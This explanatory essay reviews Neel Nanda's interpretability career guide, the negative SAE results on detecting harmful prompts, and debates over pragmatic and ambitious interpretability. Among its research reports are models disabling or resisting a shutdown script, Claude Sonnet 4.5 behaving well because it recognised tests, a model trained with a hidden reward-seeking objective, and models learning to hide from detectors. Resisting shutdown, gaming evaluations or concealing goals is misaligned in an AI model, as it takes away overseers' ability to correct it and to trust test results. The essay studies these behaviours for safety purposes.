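Nanda's order, which puts engineering skills before judgement, still seems sensible even though agents already have those skills, because a researcher needs them to supervise an agent. Someone who has never trained a model may not realise that rerunning it can produce a better score by luck. But beginners could spend less time writing routine code and more time designing controls and interpreting results. They could also start the taste exercises during the throwaway projects, although Nanda tells them not to worry about taste that early. Agents may make taste quicker to learn, since a beginner who can test an idea overnight will see more ideas fail. Nobody seems to have tried teaching people this way and measured the results.

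### Writing up the work

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda calls the last stage of a project "distillation". The researcher already believes the result and now has to convince other people. Nanda recommends building a paper around one to three claims, because readers will remember only a few sentences. Everything else in the paper should support those claims or explain why they matter.

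Nanda writes in layers. He starts with the claims and the story that connects them, then writes the abstract, then a bullet-point outline, which is often the best thing to show a mentor. Next he does the introduction and figures, and finally the full text. Many people read only the abstract and introduction, so those deserve far more time per word. Writing up a project often reveals an experiment the researcher forgot to run, which is a good reason not to leave the writing until the final week.

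Researchers usually overestimate how much their readers know because they have spent months on the project. Nanda treats this mistake as almost inevitable and recommends asking people who know the field but not the project for criticism. He finds language models useful for feedback and for getting past writer's block, but he doesn't want them to write the paper.

The papers that agents wrote in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment have the problems this advice is meant to prevent. One had no figures in its main text, while the human authors' version had 15. A reviewer called the agent's paper "dense and heavily hedged". When AI reviewers criticised the experiments, the agents mostly added caveats. Nanda wants researchers to admit limitations too, but adding a caveat is worse than running the missing experiment when there is still time.

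Beginners can start with a blog post. Turning a good post into a preprint takes little more work, and Nanda thinks people overestimate how good a workshop paper has to be. Conference papers are harder and depend more on luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite trials in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

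### Finding a mentor

Nanda calls a good mentor an incredible accelerator. A mentor can suggest ideas before the learner has developed research taste, point out relevant papers, look for flaws in results and notice when the learner lacks skills they didn't know existed. When he began supervising, he was surprised how much difference a weekly meeting made.

Nanda advises against emailing famous researchers, who are busy and get many such emails. He replies to the ones he gets by inviting the sender to apply to his MATS stream. He recommends writing to first authors, who are more likely to have time and enjoy the attention than the senior researchers whose names often come last. The email, he says, should open with the most impressive facts about the sender and ask for something small, such as a chat about the recipient's paper, rather than months of supervision.

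Nanda also recommends linking to some research that builds on the recipient's work, since language models have made it easy to fake interest. Agents can now do much of that research too, so a replication alone is less impressive than it was in 2025. An intelligent account of what surprised the sender might work better.

Most of the support for Nanda's advice is his own experience with selected MATS scholars, whose publication record has no comparison group. A fairer test would compare people he narrowly accepted with people he narrowly rejected, but it would still measure the combined effect of supervision, funding, colleagues and advice. Nobody appears to have published figures on how people do with the guide alone.

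### Jobs and PhDs

Employers have little information about applicants, all of whom try to look ideal, so Nanda thinks they rely on evidence that is hard to fake. The best evidence is a public record of finished research, which can show taste, experimental design, productivity and scepticism about one's own results, all of which are difficult to judge in an interview. Nanda thinks exaggeration is normal in references, especially in the United States, so they help mainly when they come from someone the employer trusts.

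Industry labs also want strong engineers. One reader of the guide objected that people who avoid large computing jobs, as Nanda recommends for early projects, don't learn skills that industry wants. Nanda partly concedes this in the guide, writing that his curriculum is often enough for academic labs but that most industry labs set a much higher engineering bar, because their researchers share a large, complex codebase with hundreds of colleagues. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his own team turns down otherwise promising people.

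His advice still makes sense for a first project, where waiting days for a training run would teach very little. But he never says when to start on larger systems, and he admits he has no great advice on learning to work with them beyond doing it, perhaps alongside a more experienced programmer. A reader who wants an industry job should probably make one of their later projects a contribution to a large open-source library.

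Nanda has no PhD and admits this biases him. He says a PhD gives people unusual freedom to pursue a niche topic for years and is a good place to learn to set their own research agenda. The drawbacks he cites are low pay, pressure to publish and the four to six years a student could have spent gaining experience in industry. Supervision also varies enormously, and a bad supervisor can make a student miserable.

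Nanda thinks the choice of supervisor or manager matters more than the choice between academia and industry. He recommends talking privately to a supervisor's current students and choosing someone with time over someone famous. He says PhD students should seriously consider their other options at least every six months and be willing to leave for a better one. They can often take a year's leave first, which makes trying another job much less risky.

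Nanda's own career is weak evidence that others don't need a PhD. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he attributed his success mostly to luck, because he joined a tiny field just as it began to grow and quickly became one of its most experienced people. Newcomers now compete with everyone who has joined since.

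## Choosing what to work on: sparse autoencoders, reverse engineering and practical tests

Once learners have finished their throwaway projects, Nanda wants them to avoid fads, which are lines of research that many people pursue for about a year and then drop after finding their limits. Newcomers often don't realise that the field has moved on from the papers they are reading.

### Three fads

One fad is the study of toy models, small networks that researchers train on algorithmic tasks such as modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). Nanda did this himself in his work on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule. He thinks this research has already established its main finding, that such networks are sometimes interpretable. He doubts that more detailed findings will carry over to real models, because the tasks are so artificial.

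He also discourages papers that only identify a circuit, the set of components a model uses for one task. Researchers usually find circuits by patching or disabling components. In the best-known example, from 2022, they worked out which parts of GPT-2 Small complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Nanda's main contribution to this work was a tool, TransformerLens. He still thinks patching is worth learning, but he complains that people found a circuit and then didn't know what to do next. The components often had no single clear meaning, so it was hard to dig deeper. A paper now has to use its circuit to reveal something less obvious about the model.

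The third fad, which Nanda admits is the most controversial choice, is incremental work on SAEs. He means small improvements to the design, and projects that apply an SAE to a new problem just to see what happens. He includes some of his own papers in this category.

He is not telling people to abandon SAEs, and he still recommends:

- using them to explore strange behaviour, especially when the researcher doesn't know what to look for
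- including them among the methods compared on a practical task
- trying a substantially different way of splitting activations into parts, or fixing a conceptual flaw in SAEs
- building attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches an answer through units that are easier to interpret than whole layers. These rely on transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation.

Others have also kept developing the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June include a new variant that averages over a turn of conversation.

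### Testing SAEs on harmful prompts

In March 2025, Nanda's team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, even when the prompt contains a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards).

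They expected SAEs to have one advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the residual stream, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE units is less able to do that, so it might work better on such prompts.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful requests. They also paired some harmful text with innocent tasks, such as counting its words, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting violent vocabulary. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. All the activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

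The linear probe was almost perfect. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on held-out prompts of the familiar kind and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data, but probes that combined several units could. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that this took about 20 units, though their detailed results show most of the gap closing at five. On unfamiliar prompts the multi-unit probes got noticeably worse and the linear probe didn't, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted.

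The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text rather than real chats, so the team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. Another experiment suggests that the SAE discarded information that was most useful to the probe on unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 with the extra chat training).

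SAEs did help the team clean up the data. One of the units that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, found that simpler methods could detect similar flaws.

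Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't really test SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might lose to a linear probe, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. Nanda replied that this was just one of several disappointing results, and that if people study SAEs for their practical value, SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about. The experiment is fairly weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but much better evidence that someone who wants to detect harmful prompts and has labelled examples should start with a linear probe.

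Marks prefers tests in which people use what they understand about the units. In one, a classifier predicts professions from biographies but relies partly on gender. Researchers can remove the SAE units for gender even without data that separates gender from profession. But simply deleting gendered words also worked well, which made Marks less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases.

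### Why better reconstruction wasn't enough

An SAE approximates an activation vector x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where the d's are fixed directions, each f gives the activity of one unit, and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping most of the f's at zero. During 2024, Nanda's team and others judged new designs largely by how small they could make the error at a given level of sparsity.

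An SAE with a small reconstruction error can still leave out the information someone needs. Suppose 99% of the variance in a model's activations comes from the topic of the prompt and 1% from whether the user means harm. An SAE that reproduces the topic perfectly but leaves out intent would explain 99% of the variance, but it couldn't be used to detect harmful intent.

A small reconstruction error also doesn't show that the units match concepts the model uses. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the units against, but researchers can make artificial data whose true features they know. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on such data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to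 performance on practical tasks.

### The case against complete reverse engineering

Nanda used to be very excited about ambitious reverse engineering, but in the 2025 guide he calls the dream of completely reverse engineering a model "basically doomed". He thinks models have some understandable high-level structure that drives their important actions, plus a very long tail of small heuristics and biases.

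Suppose 30 mechanisms explain 95% of a model's behaviour and tens of thousands of tiny ones explain the rest. Someone who understands the 30 can probably diagnose a common failure, but can't rule out that one of the others will cause trouble in a rare situation. This is why Nanda thinks people can mostly ignore the tiny mechanisms for practical purposes, but not if they want guarantees.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Smith, Nanda and their co-authors, adds several technical obstacles. SAEs still leave a significant error, and larger ones keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed. When a researcher disables one component of a model, others compensate (self-repair), which can make an important component look unimportant. Modern models also reason in long chains and use outside tools, so researchers have more to explain than a single pass through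 the network.

Smith and Nanda say they can't rule out that complete reverse engineering is possible. Nanda has become more optimistic about interpretability's usefulness for safety, because partial understanding has already produced results. In the guide he recommends studying reasoning models, explaining strange failures, and testing methods on real safety problems. One of his examples is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious much more broadly. Researchers traced this partly to SAE units associated with film villains, and Nanda still supports using SAEs for this kind of exploration.

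### Auditing games

Nanda particularly likes auditing games, in which one group hides something in a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever the systems that score AI answers in training tend to reward, even when they reward it by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal.

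In the guide, Nanda ranks two interpretability teams first and third and a black-box team second, and calls the result a bit ambiguous. He leaves out the fourth team, which failed and could only query the model, while the successful teams also had its weights and training data. That makes the result harder to interpret, because the data may have mattered more than the weights. Smith and Nanda note that some documents in the dataset were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search. Marks says that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a good baseline. The game shows that auditors with enough access can find a hidden goal, but it doesn't show that they needed interpretability to do so.

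### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The December 2025 post turns Nanda's preference for practical tests into a procedure. A researcher starts with a goal for future AI, such as evaluating whether a model is safe, and picks a smaller problem whose solution would help, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. The researcher then needs a proxy task on a current model, such as finding a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested and suppressing that effect.

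A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researcher believe they had made progress on the real problem. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" might get a perfect score on a badly chosen dataset but miss every lie told without that sentence. Researchers therefore have to keep checking whether the task still represents what they care about.

People can also start by exploring something that interests them. Smith and Nanda suggest setting a time limit, often two weeks, and then looking for an objective way to test what they found. A correct prediction about how the model will respond to a change is enough. If they can't find a test, they should usually move on.

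Whatever the project, they recommend trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before anything complicated. Prompting and reading the reasoning were enough in the self-preservation project, which investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused because it had been told both to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. Once the researchers said clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. That explanation may not cover other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

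### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case

The post's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The company ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%.

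The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't beat it, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions. Smith and Nanda therefore see the case as support for simple methods and partial understanding. They acknowledge that the vector might contain some concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they doubt this.

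Lindsey reports that several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not make it blackmail anyone. They may have removed the words without removing the awareness, or the vector that led to blackmail may have had some other effect. Because the 8% figure depends on the choice of vector, it is more useful as evidence that the 0% was misleading than as a measurement of the model's true rate.

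The project also didn't follow the recommended procedure closely. It began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result, but not especially helpful along the way. Smith and Nanda answer that Lindsey's team has unusually good research taste and early access to new models, so most researchers need more structure. That seems right for beginners, who don't have that taste or access.

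### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, worries that asking how each project will make an impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and Ngo thinks they would have done worse science if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years.

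Smith and Nanda accept that curiosity-driven research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to keep doing it. But they think too many researchers will choose it because they enjoy it. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replies more broadly that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, practical improvements. Examples of famous scientists don't settle this, because we don't hear about the people who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. Even so, Ngo's argument counts against a strict two-week limit for someone who is still learning from an unusual problem.

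Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says the disappointing results were entirely foreseeable. He left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems, and he blames its popularity partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. One commenter defended paying close attention to a few people, arguing that some have far more impact than others. Hendrycks deserves credit for expressing his doubts early, but the setbacks mostly concern SAEs and complete reverse engineering. Nanda considers linear probes, which also use model internals, a highly competitive way to monitor AI systems for misuse with little compute.

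Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger. A debugger can expose assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Someone who knows why a safety method works also has a better chance of predicting when it will fail on a new kind of AI.

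Gao also thinks there has been measurable progress. The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 Small included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It did so by training new, sparser models that are easier to interpret, which is different from explaining an existing model. But Gao admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

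One commenter replied that a person could never fully understand a modern model, because it contains too much detail about the world. The commenter also wondered how the ambitious approach would differ from the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable. The ambitious approach might still last better. Another commenter pointed out that optimising a model against a simple detector encourages it to hide whatever the detector looks for. Deeper understanding might make hiding harder, although nobody has shown this for a frontier model.

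### New evidence about neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that concepts must overlap when a network has more of them than neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people had misread much of the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained.

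Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have broadened what they detect during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the 90% a rough number, because it depends on what counts as one function and how many weak activations to include. It is still far higher than the figure from a 2023 OpenAI project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

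Goodfire tested the idea more formally a month later. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado doesn't look much like random text. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair.

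Anthropic researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), reporting that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

These findings weaken one of Nanda's reasons for giving up on circuits, which was that the components had no clear meaning. If neurons do have clear meanings, researchers may be able to make more progress on circuits without training an SAE first. The 73% result is also a small step towards one of Gao's tests, which replaces a model's activations with ones predicted from explanations and checks whether the model still works. But describing each neuron doesn't explain how millions of them work together, and errors that are tolerable for one neuron could add up across the whole model.

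The long tail remains a problem too. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That average could hide a large effect on rare inputs, which would matter to someone looking for a guarantee. For instance, if the damage all fell on 1% of the text, the error there would nearly quadruple.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities towards near-term safety work, much as Nanda's team had done a year earlier. The change is evidence of where the team expects to be most useful soon, and it is compatible with neurons being easier to understand than people had thought.
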